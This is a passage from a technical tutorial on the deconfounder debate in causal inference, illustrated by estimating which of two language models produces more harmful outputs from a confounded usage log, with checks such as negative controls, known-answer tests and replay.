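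According to D'Amour, this criticism prompted the three theorems in Wang and Blei's published article. In Theorem 7, the prompt features measure the risk, and only the choice of model is a treatment. D'Amour accepts this result but notes that it doesn't need a factor model. If the recorded features alone determine the risk, the evaluator can adjust for them directly, as for the column $R$ in the running example, and get −3.7 points. A factor model might still be a convenient way to condense many features into one number. But the result requires the log to contain everything needed to tell risky prompts from ordinary ones, and a few coarse labels are unlikely to be enough.

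D'Amour sees more promise in using the factor model to test whether a comparison is safe to make. An analyst would look for a function of the recorded variables that makes the causes independent, and proceed only after finding one. Unlike the deconfounder as Wang and Blei first presented it, this procedure can lead the analyst to conclude that no estimate is possible. It would be hard to carry out, because the analyst would proceed whenever a test detected no remaining dependence. A weak test would often miss real dependence, and D'Amour notes that strong tests of this kind are difficult, and sometimes impossible, to design.

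### Does independence among the causes remove confounding?

D'Amour's theorem assumes that the factor captures the confounder. Wang and Blei argued that it must, because a variable that makes the causes independent of one another captures every confounder they share. In *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) object that independence among the causes is a property of the recorded data, whereas confounding concerns potential outcomes.

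One of their worries is that the substitute confounder might absorb a mediator between a single cause and the outcome. Wang and Blei replied that pinpointing, which means that the causes determine the substitute confounder exactly, rules this out. The causes can determine a hidden variable exactly if it affects many of them, because each adds information about it. If the variable is tied to only one cause, that cause could determine it exactly only in a degenerate factor model, such as one in which the variable also completely determines the cause.

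Ogburn and colleagues also point out that a variable computed from the causes can't help predict the outcome once the causes are known, though real confounders normally can. They conclude that requiring the confounder to be an exact function of the causes rules out most of what statisticians usually mean by unmeasured confounding. Wang and Blei accept part of this, agreeing that a pinpointed confounder is "effectively observed" and saying that this is the basis of the method. Both sides therefore agree that the deconfounder, when it relies on pinpointing, uses information about the confounder that is already in the recorded causes. They disagree about how often the recorded causes in real data contain that information.

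In *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang showed that Wang and Blei's assumption of no unobserved single-cause confounders does not rule them out, because it is stated separately for each cause. Suppose one hidden variable affects the outcome and the choice of model, another affects the outcome and the prompt's length, and a third affects the outcome and the prompt's language. An analyst can combine the three into a single variable with three components, which then counts as a confounder of several causes. The analyst can distinguish this combination from a real confounder of several causes only by knowing how the data arose.

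Imai and Jiang suggested the stricter version described earlier, in which a single separator must also remove the confounding. Wang and Blei adopted it in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) and used it to answer two counterexamples that Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen had published that January in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*.

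The simpler counterexample has two causes, which in a usage log could be the choice of model (A or B) and whether the prompt has a fictional purpose. Each of the four combinations is equally common. Suppose some prompts would draw a harmful output from either model, with or without the fictional purpose, and the rest never would. Suppose also that the first kind are exactly the prompts that went to A without a fictional purpose or to B with one. The model and the fictional purpose together then show which kind a prompt is, but either one alone is no evidence.

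The log would show harm every time for two combinations and never for the other two, even though neither the model nor the framing has any effect. The two causes are independent, so a factor model has no correlation to explain. They are also independent given the result of a coin toss, but adjusting for it removes no confounding.

Wang and Blei answered that a coin toss is not a function of the causes, so the example violates pinpointing. The other counterexample also violates the stricter assumption about single-cause confounders. In an update that April, the three critics agreed that the two clarified assumptions are enough for a factor model to control for confounding. They called this version of the claim "unsurprising and uncontroversial".

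They then argued that the clarification creates a new problem. Theorem 6 and the proof of Theorem 7 use the average outcome among units with causes $a$ and factor value $z$, but if the factor is a function of the causes, most such pairs can't occur. The critics compare this to asking for the average outcome among units where $A = 1$ and $A^2 = 10$. No assumption about the shape of the outcome model can define that average. Wang and Blei had already conceded that a pinpointed factor violates overlap for the whole set of causes, and said the theorems include further conditions for this reason.

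For comparing two models, D'Amour's restatement of Theorem 7 avoids the problem because it conditions only on the chosen model and the recorded features. The evaluator can use it if the features alone determine the risk. Wang and Blei don't promise more than this for the general case. In their 2020 paper, they write that the deconfounder is "not a turnkey solution" and that researchers should still try to measure confounders. In *Multiple Causes* (2019), they prove that the method gives correct estimates when the effects are identifiable, but this result doesn't specify when they are.

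Ogburn and colleagues accept that factor models can control for confounding in some settings. Their main example is genetics, where shared ancestry leaves structure throughout the data, so an analyst can learn that structure from any large subset. A usage log could be similar if its prompts came from a few distinct communities, each with its own topics, style, preferred model and level of risk. The similarity would be weaker if risk depended on small differences in what individual users asked.

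### Fixing the answer with an outcome model

An analyst can close the free cell by assuming a particular form for the relation between harm, the causes and the hidden factor. In one of Imai and Jiang's examples, there are three yes-or-no causes and a yes-or-no factor $Z$, and each adds a fixed amount to the average outcome:

$$E[Y(a) \mid Z] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a_1 + \beta_2 a_2 + \beta_3 a_3 + sZ$$

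The factor model gives the chance that $Z = 1$ for each combination of causes. This chance usually rises along a curve. With the five features discussed earlier, it climbed steeply and then levelled off near 100%. If the harmful-output rate follows the same S-shape, the analyst can use the size of the bend to estimate $s$, the effect of risk.

The adjusted comparison depends heavily on $s$, the number of percentage points that risk adds to the rate of harmful outputs. The risky share of A's prompts is 40 percentage points higher than that of B's, so under an additive model the effect of A rather than B would be $5.7 - 0.4s$ points. The additive model is wrong for these data, because risk adds 19 points to A's rate and 28 to B's. But any single value of $s$ between 19 and 28 gives an effect between −1.9 and −5.5 points, which has the right sign.

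A bigger danger is that something else causes the bend. For example, a fictional purpose might make a harmful output more likely only when the user also claims to be a professional. An analyst who assumes that the features don't interact will attribute this pattern to hidden risk. The fit can still look excellent, because the wrong explanation accounts for the same rates. Imai and Jiang cite a textbook by Cox and Donnelly, who write that when a question has no answer without a specific model, it is "usually dangerous to resolve it parametrically".

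*Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (Saha, Bates and Shah, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind. The result requires a hidden confounder with a finite number of categories and at least three causes that are independent within each category. It also requires the average outcome in every category to be a weighted sum of functions that the analyst specifies in advance. Under some further conditions, the data then determine the weights and the average effects. The paper also provides an estimation procedure with proven error bounds, which the usual ways of fitting factor models generally lack.

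This doesn't contradict D'Amour's theorem, because the specified functions restrict the outcome. If all the causes are yes-or-no and the analyst lets every combination of causes have its own harmful-output rate in each category, the log gives only one observed rate per combination. The analyst needs at least two, and a condition of Saha and colleagues' theorem fails. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) still describes deconfounder-based methods as generally lacking identification guarantees without such restrictions.

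### Logistic or probit

Kong, Yang and Wang (2019), in *Identifiability of causal effects with multiple causes and a binary outcome*, give the positive result that seems most relevant to a harmful-or-not label. They assume the linear Gaussian factor model from D'Amour's first counterexample, with one hidden factor of variance 1. The outcome, however, is a yes-or-no variable:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid A, U) = G(\alpha_0 + \beta^\top A + \gamma U)$$

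The link function $G$ turns a score into a probability. Two common choices are the logistic curve and the probit, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Kong and colleagues prove that the effects are identified for any known link function of this type except the probit and the trivial case of a sharp step from 0 to 1. Their proof requires that the factor affect at least three causes, that the analyst know the direction of the confounding for at least one cause, and that the outcome rate vary with the causes.

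The proof relies on the shape of the curve that relates the observed outcome rate to the causes. Among units with the same causes, the hidden factor still varies, and in this model the remaining variation is normal. The curve is therefore $G$ smoothed by normal noise, and the amount of smoothing depends on $\gamma$. If $G$ is logistic, more smoothing changes the curve's shape, so an analyst with enough data can work out $\gamma$. If $G$ is the probit, the smoothed curve is still normal and only its scale changes, which a different $\beta$ can compensate for.

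For a numerical case, take three causes tied to the factor as in the linear example, and suppose the observed rates follow a probit curve with a slope of 0.4 for each cause. All of these explanations fit the data perfectly:

| Assumed effect of the factor, $\gamma$ | Implied effect of each cause, $\beta_j$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 4 | −0.11 |

With a logistic link, only one row would in principle fit the data. But when their scales are matched, the logistic and probit curves differ by at most one percentage point. The sign of an effect could therefore depend on this difference, which most analysts ignore, often choosing between the two curves out of habit or convenience.

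A larger sample would make the estimate of the observed curve more precise, but it wouldn't show which part of the shape comes from the link function and which from the hidden factor. If the true link is logistic and an analyst assumes one that is already slightly smoothed, the analyst will attribute less of the observed smoothing to the factor and get a smaller $\gamma$ and different effects. Kong and colleagues' theorem guarantees a unique answer under either assumption, but both answers fit the data equally well.

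D'Amour warned about this kind of dependence in the *Comment*, citing the Heckman model, a widely used correction for selective samples. Analysts found that the model's conclusions could change starkly depending on how thick the hidden variables' tails were assumed to be. The usual Gaussian assumption had concealed this sensitivity. Ordinary uncertainty intervals don't reveal the problem because they are calculated as if the assumed form were correct. As the sample grows, they shrink around one answer even though others fit just as well. The tails matter especially for harmful outputs, which are usually rare. Three standard deviations below the midpoint, the matched logistic and probit curves give rates of about 0.6% and 0.1%.

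Kong and colleagues found in simulations that their estimates beat naive regression when the conditions held and were fairly robust to some errors in the outcome model. They caution, however, that identification depends on their assumptions about both the causes and the outcome. The causes must follow a normal distribution, and those in a usage log don't, because the choice between model A and model B has only two values, as do many prompt features. The theorem also allows only one hidden factor. If risk and prompt length each produce their own correlations among the causes, infinitely many sets of effects will generally fit the data again, even with a logistic link.

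## How much bias remains, and how to check for it

An evaluator might still use the deconfounder as an approximation if it leaves less bias than making no correction. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, derived formulas for the remaining bias and reran the method's published tests. They compared the deconfounder with naive regression, which uses all the observed causes and does not adjust for hidden confounding.

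### What the substitute confounder adds

As Ogburn and colleagues pointed out, a variable computed from the causes can't help predict the outcome once the causes are known. The substitute confounder is such a variable, so with $\hat Z = f(A)$,

$$E[Y \mid A, \hat Z] = E[Y \mid A, f(A)] = E[Y \mid A]$$

A sufficiently flexible regression on the causes can make any adjustment that the substitute would, so the factor model only helps in choosing that regression's functional form.

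As described earlier, a linear regression on both the causes and a linear substitute has no unique solution. Published applications get around this in three ways. Some draw the substitute at random from its inferred distribution, which with unlimited data leaves exactly the same bias as naive regression. Others penalise large coefficients, and the bias then approaches that of naive regression as the number of causes grows. The third way is the subset deconfounder, which leaves out most of the causes and has a different bias.

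Grimmer and colleagues also prove a more general result. If pinpointing holds, the causes are continuous, and each cause has the same effect on every unit, then any version of the deconfounder that converges to the right answer converges to the same answer as a flexible naive regression. This is because if the confounder can be recovered from infinitely many causes, it can still be recovered after the analyst sets aside the one of interest. An evaluator could therefore remove the confounding without a factor model by using the features to predict the choice of model and harm separately, then relating the two sets of prediction errors.

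If the causes are continuous and finite in number, and the confounder's contribution to the outcome adds to theirs, the deconfounder doesn't converge to the true causal effect unless its errors happen to cancel.

The factor model might still reduce the amount of data needed. If hundreds of features depend on one or two hidden variables, and the analyst knows the right factor model, estimating how harm varies with those variables may be easier than estimating how it varies with every feature. Grimmer and colleagues raise this possibility but knew of no simulation that demonstrated it. Adams and Hansen (2025), in *Substitute Adjustment via Recovery of Latent Variables*, have since bounded the error from using a substitute for a hidden variable with finitely many values, such as "risky" and "ordinary". In their simulations, the approach can work when the analyst recovers the hidden variable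 with little error. Their result concerns the accuracy of the adjusted regression, not whether that regression measures a causal effect.

### The bias with one hidden factor

Take the linear model from D'Amour's first counterexample, with a hidden factor of variance 1. Let the loading $\theta_j$ be the strength of the factor's effect on cause $j$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of each cause's own noise. As before, $\beta_j$ is the effect of cause $j$ on the outcome and $\gamma$ is the effect of the factor. With unlimited data, naive regression misses the effect of cause $j$ by

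$$\text{bias}_j = \frac{\theta_j\,\gamma}{\sigma^2 + \sum_l \theta_l^2}$$

Every feature that the factor affects makes the denominator larger, so the bias shrinks as the evaluator records more of them.

For the subset deconfounder with one cause of interest, $F$, the bias is

$$\text{bias}_F = -\,\theta_F\,\frac{\sum_{l \neq F} \theta_l \beta_l}{\sum_{l \neq F} \theta_l^2}$$

The factor's effect on the outcome, $\gamma$, doesn't appear, because the substitute removes all the confounding in this linear case. The bias comes instead from the effects of the causes that the regression leaves out. (The 2020 draft prints this formula without the minus sign, but the preceding step of its proof has one.)

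To apply these formulas to a usage log, treat the choice of model as a continuous variable, with higher values meaning model A. Let the hidden factor be risk, with a loading of 1 on the choice of model and 0.5 on each prompt feature. The noise variance is 1, the effect of risk on harm is 1, and each feature has its own effect of 0.1 on harm. The biases in the estimated effect of the model are then:

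| | 10 features | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive regression | +0.22 | +0.04 | +0.004 |
| Subset deconfounder | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

If the true effect were −0.1, naive regression would estimate −0.06 with 100 features and +0.12 with 10, which has the wrong sign. The subset deconfounder would estimate −0.3 in both cases. If the true effect were +0.1, the subset deconfounder would estimate −0.1, however many features the log contained.

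The subset deconfounder goes wrong here because the substitute includes the choice of model. Up to scale, the substitute is the choice of model plus half the sum of the features. If the choice of model rises by one unit while the substitute stays fixed, the features must fall by two units in total. Each unit adds 0.1 to harm, so this fall lowers harm by 0.2, and the regression attributes that reduction to the model.

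An evaluator can avoid this error by fitting the factor model to the features alone. In this linear example, the bias would then equal that of naive regression, because the substitute would contain all the information about risk in the features.

### What more features can do

Wang and Blei are right that a confounder that affects many recorded variables leaves evidence in them, and the table shows that using this evidence can remove most of the bias. In the example with 10 features, a comparison that ignores the features is off by 0.75, and a plain regression on the features reduces this to 0.22.

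The same happens in the two-model log. Suppose, as before, that each feature appears in 60% of risky prompts and 20% of ordinary ones, independently of the others and of the choice of model. Suppose also that the features have no effect of their own on harm. With unlimited data, the evaluator can group prompts by the number of features present, compare the models within each group, and average over the whole log:

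| Features recorded | Model A | Model B | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 4.8% | +5.7 points |
| 5 | 8.5% | 7.1% | +1.4 points |
| 10 | 7.7% | 8.5% | −0.8 points |
| 20 | 7.0% | 9.7% | −2.7 points |
| Risk itself | 6.7% | 10.4% | −3.7 points |

With five features, A still looks more harmful. With ten, the estimated effect has the right sign, and using 20 removes most of the error. Real features would probably reduce the error less, because many of them repeat the same information.

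Adding features doesn't help much if each new one is less related to risk than the last. Grimmer and colleagues give an example in which the $j$-th cause has a loading of $1/j^2$, so the squared loadings sum to less than 1.09 even with infinitely many causes. With $\sigma^2$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 1, naive regression would stay biased by 0.48 for the first cause. Pinpointing requires what they call "strong infinite confounding", in which the sum grows without limit.

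More features also can't remove a single-cause confounder. Suppose the linear example has a second hidden variable that affects only the choice of model, with a loading of 1, and harm, with an effect of 1. It could represent knowledge of a jailbreak that works on one model. Naive regression is then biased by 0.56 with 10 features and 0.51 with 100. The bias never falls below 0.5 because, even if the features revealed risk perfectly, half the remaining variation in the choice of model would come from the second confounder.

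As the number of features grows, the subset deconfounder's bias would approach 0.3, because its own error of −0.2 partly cancels the 0.5. This cancellation is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. If the features made harm less likely instead of more, the errors would add up to 0.7.

### Replications of the published simulations

Grimmer and colleagues reran all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and tutorials. Two designs came from *The medical deconfounder* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which applies the method to health records and describes its substitute confounder as guaranteed to capture every confounder shared by several medications. The table gives root-mean-square errors for five of the designs. Where it gives two figures, each is for a different cause.

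| Simulation | Naive regression | Deconfounder | True confounder included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two medications | 0.125, 0.164 | 0.690, 0.897 | 0.032, 0.033 |
| Fifty medications | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Tutorial with a yes-or-no outcome | 0.211, 0.130 | 0.269, 0.211 | – |
| Genetic variants | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Smoking, as a multiple of the naive error | 1 | 0.88 to 1.32 | 0.04 |

The bias formula explains the naive errors in the first row. With loadings of 0.3 and 0.4, a confounder effect of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, it gives biases of 0.12 and 0.16, which match the simulation. The deconfounder did much worse because its substitute was almost an exact function of the two causes, which made the regression unstable.

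Grimmer and colleagues then built a more stable version that used standard PCA and a penalty on large coefficients. Its errors fell to 0.031 and 0.149, smaller than naive regression's for both medications. But the first medication's true effect was zero, and the penalty pulls estimates towards zero. When they changed that effect to −0.3, the errors became 0.191 and 0.106, worse than naive regression for one medication and better for the other.

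The tutorial with a yes-or-no outcome is the closest of the six to a harmful-or-not label. It originally showed a single simulated dataset, in which the deconfounder's confidence intervals contained the true effects and those of naive regression did not. Over 100,000 datasets, the deconfounder was closer to the truth on both causes in only 42% of them, and its intervals contained the truth more often mainly because they were wider. The tutorial had added random noise to the substitute to make the regression solvable, and the results depended heavily on the amount. The errors rose to about 17 with a hundredth of the original noise, and were almost the same as those of naive regression with ten times the original noise.

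In the sixth design, a tutorial with squared causes, the deconfounder did beat naive regression at the original setting, where the two causes had a correlation of 0.4. It did much worse at moderately negative correlations, and the difference disappeared with many causes. A regression that included the product of the two causes did at least as well throughout.

The genetic simulation is a weak test. Even including the true confounder didn't reduce the overall error, so there was almost nothing for any method to correct. Privacy restrictions also kept Grimmer and colleagues from using the original genetic data, so they used a synthetic version. Their result therefore doesn't refute the larger gains that Wang and Blei reported for other genetic simulations. But it shows that a small average gain can hide a loss on the variants that matter, which are those with an effect. The deconfounder was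 slightly worse than naive regression on these variants (about 0.745 against 0.737) and slightly better on variants with no effect (0.123 against 0.127).

In their reruns, Grimmer and colleagues replaced some fitting methods with more stable ones, held the true effects fixed where the original drew new ones each time, and dropped the step that hides some data for the predictive check. Most of these changes should help the deconfounder or leave it unaffected, but it still had no consistent advantage.

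### The subset deconfounder as causes are added

Grimmer and colleagues designed another simulation to test their formula for the subset deconfounder, the variant closest to the evaluator's problem. One hidden factor affects every cause equally and strongly, which is the most favourable situation for finding it. The table shows the average error as the number of causes grows:

| True effects of the causes | Method | 3 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
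|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | Naive regression | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| All 10 | Subset deconfounder | 10.000 | 10.000 | 10.000 | 10.000 | 10.000 |
| All 100 | Subset deconfounder | 100.000 | 100.000 | 100.000 | 100.000 | 100.000 |
| Random, with mean 1 | Subset deconfounder | 1.465 | 1.283 | 1.362 | 1.195 | 1.026 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | Subset deconfounder | 0.611 | 0.293 | 0.091 | 0.054 | 0.033 |

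Naive regression had nearly the same errors in all four cases. With 200 causes, it almost matched the 0.010 error of a regression that included the true confounder.

When every cause has the same effect, the subset deconfounder estimates that effect as zero, whether it is actually 10 or 100. Because the loadings are equal, the substitute is proportional to the sum of the causes. That sum accounts for the causes' entire effect on the outcome, so the regression attributes none of it to the single cause.

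The error goes away only if the other causes' effects average out to zero or become negligible. Geneticists may have reason to assume this, since most variants probably don't affect a given trait. An evaluator has less reason to assume it about prompt features. People often record a feature, such as a violent topic or a request for instructions, because they expect it to make harm more likely.

### The film study

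Wang and Blei's film data cover 901 actors and 2,828 films, and the estimates below use a Poisson factorisation with 50 hidden variables. Some of these estimates are implausible, which we can tell without knowing the true effects. Grimmer and colleagues found that the deconfounder's largest estimate was for Stan Lee, the comic-book writer who makes brief cameos in films based on his characters. By this estimate, his presence multiplies a film's revenue by 9.29, and his roughly 200 seconds on screen in the Marvel films brought in a total of $15.5 billion. Naive regression gives almost the same multiplier, 9.31.

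The rankings changed when Grimmer and colleagues fitted the same factor model again:

| Method | Largest estimated multiples of revenue |
|---|---|
| Naive regression | Stan Lee 9.31, John Ratzenberger 9.26, Sacha Baron Cohen 7.09 |
| Deconfounder, original fit | Stan Lee 9.29, John Ratzenberger 8.29, Sacha Baron Cohen 8.12 |
| Deconfounder, refitted | Courteney Cox 15.32, Tom Cruise 14.74, John Ratzenberger 11.13 |
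| Regression with the film's budget, no factor model | Sacha Baron Cohen 6.93, Brian Doyle Murray 4.08, Conrad Vernon 4.04 |

Tom Cruise's estimated effect rose from 3.46 to 14.74 between the two fits, although both used the same data. Adjusting for the budget took Stan Lee out of the top 25, which puts his estimate below 2.7. Budget is the kind of shared confounder that the 50 hidden variables should have captured, yet adjusting for that one recorded column corrected an error they had missed.

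The subset deconfounder gave different but equally odd results. It ranked the voice actor Jess Harnell first, with a multiple of 13.49, because his films in the data are mostly expensive ones from the *Transformers* series.

Wang, Zhang and Blei responded to the draft in July 2020 by posting new reference code. The code corrected an error in how the smoking study hid data for the predictive check, and its film analysis includes budget and running time. The journal version of the critique, Grimmer, Knox and Stewart's *Naive regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2023), repeats the $15.5 billion figure but summarizes the replications more even-handedly than the draft. According to the draft, the deconfounder does not consistently outperform naive regression, while the published abstract states that neither method consistently outperforms the other. It recommends neither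 as a replacement for careful research design.

### Checking the factor model's predictions

An evaluator who tries the deconfounder anyway should start with the predictive check, because it takes little work and a failure shows that the factor model missed some structure, possibly including the part related to risk.

Passing the check means much less than failing it, because the check examines only the causes, while the bias also depends on how the causes and the hidden variables affect the outcome. In the linear example above, a one-factor model is exactly right and would pass, but the subset deconfounder is still off by 0.2. The second confounder may not cause a failure either, because a factor model can treat it as extra noise in the choice of language model. It would still leave the estimate off by 0.5.

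Grimmer and colleagues tested the check by simulating 10,000 units with 100 causes and one hidden variable that affected the causes nonlinearly. They estimated the substitute confounder with a deep exponential family. Fits that passed the check had about the same average error as fits that failed. Naive regression had the lowest error in every run. The error among fits that passed averaged 5.8 times that of naive regression. A simple two-factor PCA did better, at 1.8 times, even though its linear form was wrong.

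The flexible model's poor performance shows the risk of trying more and more complex factor models until one passes the check. This selects for a good description of the features, which may not give a good estimate of the effect.

### Refitting with other seeds and factor counts

Many factor models start from random values, set by a number called the seed, and different seeds can lead to different solutions. The evaluator should therefore refit the model with several seeds and different numbers of factors, then compare the estimated effects. This check requires only computing time, and it would have exposed the problem in the film study.

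It would also have exposed one in the smoking study. Grimmer and colleagues fitted each factor model four times to identical data. These are the errors for the first cause as multiples of the naive error, so values below 1 are improvements:

| Factor model and adjustment | Fit 1 | Fit 2 | Fit 3 | Fit 4 | Best-fitting of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one factor, reconstructed causes | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
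| Quadratic, one factor, substitute | 0.66 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| Quadratic, two factors, substitute | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.01 | 2.65 |

An analyst who ran only the first fit would have reported an improvement with all three. Choosing the best fit doesn't solve the problem, as the last column shows. The linear version beat naive regression in all four fits, but its best-scoring fit out of 20 did worse than naive regression. The study observed only two causes, so a model with two or more factors could in principle reproduce them exactly, which may explain some of the instability.

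The evaluator should also vary the fitting algorithm and any penalty on the coefficients. In another of the method's tutorials, on breast tumour features, an approximate algorithm added so much noise to the substitute that including the substitute barely changed the naive estimates. When Grimmer and colleagues used standard PCA and a penalised regression, the coefficient for mean tumour radius shrank from −3.10 to −0.81. They found that the new value depended entirely on the size of the penalty.

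If reasonable choices give effects with different signs, the evaluator can't say from this analysis which model is more harmful. Agreement between fits is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a method can be consistently wrong. For example, naive regression gives the same wrong estimate, +1.4 points, every time it is fit to the two-model log with five features.

### An outcome the model cannot have affected

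The evaluator can also run the whole analysis on a negative control outcome, which is an outcome on which the model has no effect. If the adjusted estimate is far from zero, some confounding probably remains.

A moderator's label on the opening prompt would work for this check, provided the moderator sees only the prompt. The user wrote the prompt before the model replied, so the choice of model can't have changed the label. The company may still have the label even if it later deletes the prompt's text. The check could also use whether the same user received a harmful output in the month before either model was released.

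Suppose the moderator flags 80% of risky prompts and 5% of ordinary ones. In the two-model log, it flags 42.5% of A's prompts and 12.5% of B's, a gap of 30 points. Adjusting for the five features described earlier reduces the gap to 16 points, and adjusting for 20 features reduces it to 3. An evaluator could therefore see, without knowing the true effect, that five features were not enough.

This check works only if the evaluator keeps the label out of the factor model and the regression, even though a label so closely related to risk would improve the adjustment. *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions* (Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) studies a family of methods that use negative controls for adjustment instead, as proxies that help correct for hidden confounding.

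A gap near zero shows only that the adjustment has accounted for confounders that affect the control outcome. If users share a jailbreak phrase that the moderator doesn't detect, the gap can be near zero while the estimate for harmful outputs is still biased. The check can also give a false alarm. If a moderator over-flags prompts in one language and speakers of that language prefer A, a gap can remain even if language has no effect on harm.

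### A test with a known answer

The most direct check is to create a confounded log for which the evaluator already knows the effect. *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (2020), by Gentzel and colleagues, describes the general approach. The evaluator starts with data that record all the potential outcomes, chooses which one to reveal in a way that depends on a confounder, and compares a method's estimate with the known effect. Gentzel and colleagues note that few experiments record every potential outcome. A crossed evaluation of language models does, because it runs every model on every prompt. Jin and Syrgkanis test their method on resampled benchmarks.

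For the two-model example, the evaluator would take a crossed evaluation of 20,000 prompts, 6,000 of them risky, and do the following:

1. Record the true effect, which is the difference between the two models' rates on all the prompts (−3.7 points).
2. Assign each risky prompt to A with probability 5/6 and each ordinary one with probability 5/14.
3. Keep the assigned model's output and delete the other one.
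4. Delete the column that marks risk, leaving the prompt features, the assigned model and the harm label.
5. Run the deconfounder and naive regression on this log, and compare both with the true effect.
6. Repeat with new random assignments.

On average, this reproduces the original log, with its misleading difference of +5.7 points. Every prompt stays in the data, so the population doesn't change. If a method returned +1.4, it would have removed nearly half of the error, but we would still choose the wrong model.

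#### Drawing the log from a randomised test

When each prompt has only one answer, from a model assigned at random, the evaluator has to create confounding by discarding prompts. A careless rule for discarding them can change the population of prompts. An algorithm by Gentzel and colleagues draws a model for each prompt, with probabilities that depend on the confounder, and keeps the prompt only if that model answered it. Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023) prove in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* that this earlier algorithm can change the population.

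Suppose the randomised test sent 30% of prompts to A and the rest to B. With the probabilities from step 2, the earlier algorithm would keep 37% of risky prompts and 56% of ordinary ones, so risky prompts would make up 22% of the log instead of 30%. The effect on that mix of prompts is −3.0 points, so a perfect method would appear to be wrong by 0.7 points.

Keith and colleagues fix this with rejection sampling. If $P(m)$ is the share of prompts that the test sent to model $m$, and $P^*(m \mid r)$ is the desired share among prompts of risk $r$, the evaluator keeps each prompt with probability

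$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{P^*(m \mid r)}{P(m)}$$

where $K$ is the largest value that the second fraction takes. In the example, this keeps every risky prompt that A answered, 9% of the risky prompts that B answered, 43% of A's ordinary prompts and 33% of B's. Overall, it keeps 36% of risky prompts and 36% of ordinary ones, so the mix doesn't change.

In a simulation with the same 30–70 split, Keith and colleagues gave a regression the true confounder and the correct functional form, so it should have recovered the effect. On logs from the earlier algorithm, it was off by 0.222 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true effect. With rejection sampling, the error was 0.009 and the intervals contained the true effect 97% of the time. With a 50–50 split, both algorithms worked well.

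#### Making the test informative

A known-answer test can fail to distinguish good methods from bad ones if the log is small or the confounding is weak. Keith and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the error without adjustment to the error after adjusting for the true confounder, over many random draws. The test is useful only if the unadjusted error is usually larger. In the two-model example with 20,000 prompts, the unadjusted comparison is off by 9.4 points, while a comparison adjusted for risk itself would typically be off by about 0.4. With 1,000 prompts, the adjusted error would typically be nearly 2 points, which is still small enough for the test to detect a large failure.

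Their demonstration uses a design that suits an evaluator. A website for scholarly papers had randomly varied the order of two buttons and recorded whether visitors clicked one of them. Keith and colleagues took 4,379 of these records, all for papers in physics or medicine, and made the button order depend on the field. They then hid the field and gave each method only the words of the title and abstract, from which a classifier could identify the field almost perfectly.

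Without any adjustment, the average error was 21% of the true effect, and adjusting for the field itself reduced it to 12%. Among the text-based methods, one estimator had an error of 13% with decision trees and 191% with a linear model. The text contained the confounder in both cases, so having that information did not guarantee a small error.

The evaluator must also decide what the artificial choice of model should depend on. Making it depend on a broad harm category is an easy test, because topic labels and other features will reveal the category. A harder test makes it depend on each prompt's average harmful-output rate across several other models in the crossed evaluation. This rate measures difficulty directly, including the part that depends on exact wording and that the recorded features miss. If the deconfounder passes the easy test but fails the harder one, its estimate from the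 real log is only as reliable as the evidence that users choose models by topic.

An evaluator with a crossed evaluation of A and B already knows the effect on those prompts and doesn't need the deconfounder for them. The known-answer test is more useful when the real log covers different prompts, or when one of its models is no longer available. The evaluator can then run the test on other models, using the same features and a similar number of prompts as the log. If the method fails the test, that is a good reason not to trust it on the real log, but passing supports the method only if real users choose between models in much the same way as the artificial rule does.

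## Replaying prompts and randomising the choice of model

An evaluator who can still run both models can replay each prompt through the model that didn't receive it. In the two-model example, this would supply the answers missing from the log. Averaging each model's results over all 20,000 prompts would then give the correct rates, 6.7% for A and 10.4% for B, without anyone having to label prompts as risky or infer their hidden risk from their features.

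A company can also balance the mix of future prompts by assigning each new conversation to A or B with a coin toss. Risky prompts will then make up about 30% of what each model receives, and the difference between the models' raw rates of harmful output estimates the effect. This requires no stored text, but it sends some real users to the more harmful model.

### Combining a log, an experiment and replay

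Jin and Syrgkanis study a case where replay alone is not enough, because users judge the outputs. Their causal graph has five variables: the context $X$ that the model receives, the user's unobserved state $U$, the chosen model $M$, the output $O$ and the outcome $Y$ (a score from 0 to 1). The user's state is a confounder because it affects both the choice of model and the score. The graph has no arrow from $U$ to $O$ or from $M$ to $Y$, so it assumes that the user's state doesn't affect the output once the context and model are fixed, and that the model affects the score only through its output. A user who gives an answer a lower score because of the brand name shown above it would violate the second assumption.

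The evaluator has three sources of data. The log is large, but users chose which model to use. The experiment assigns models at random and records users' scores, but it is small because random assignment disrupts people's work. Replay can produce any model's output for any stored context, but no user has scored those outputs.

Jin and Syrgkanis make five assumptions:

1. In the experiment, the assignment of models is independent of the user's state, including among users with the same context.
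2. Replay draws outputs from the same distribution as real use, and produces only outputs that could also have occurred in the experiment.
3. The same user, seeing the same context and output, would give the same distribution of scores in the log, in the experiment, and if the evaluator set the model for everyone.
4. Given the context and the model, the output is independent of the user's state. This limits the method to single exchanges.
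5. The contexts in the experiment come from the target population.

Let $r(x, o)$ be the average score that users in the experiment gave to output $o$ in context $x$. The average score of model $m$ is then

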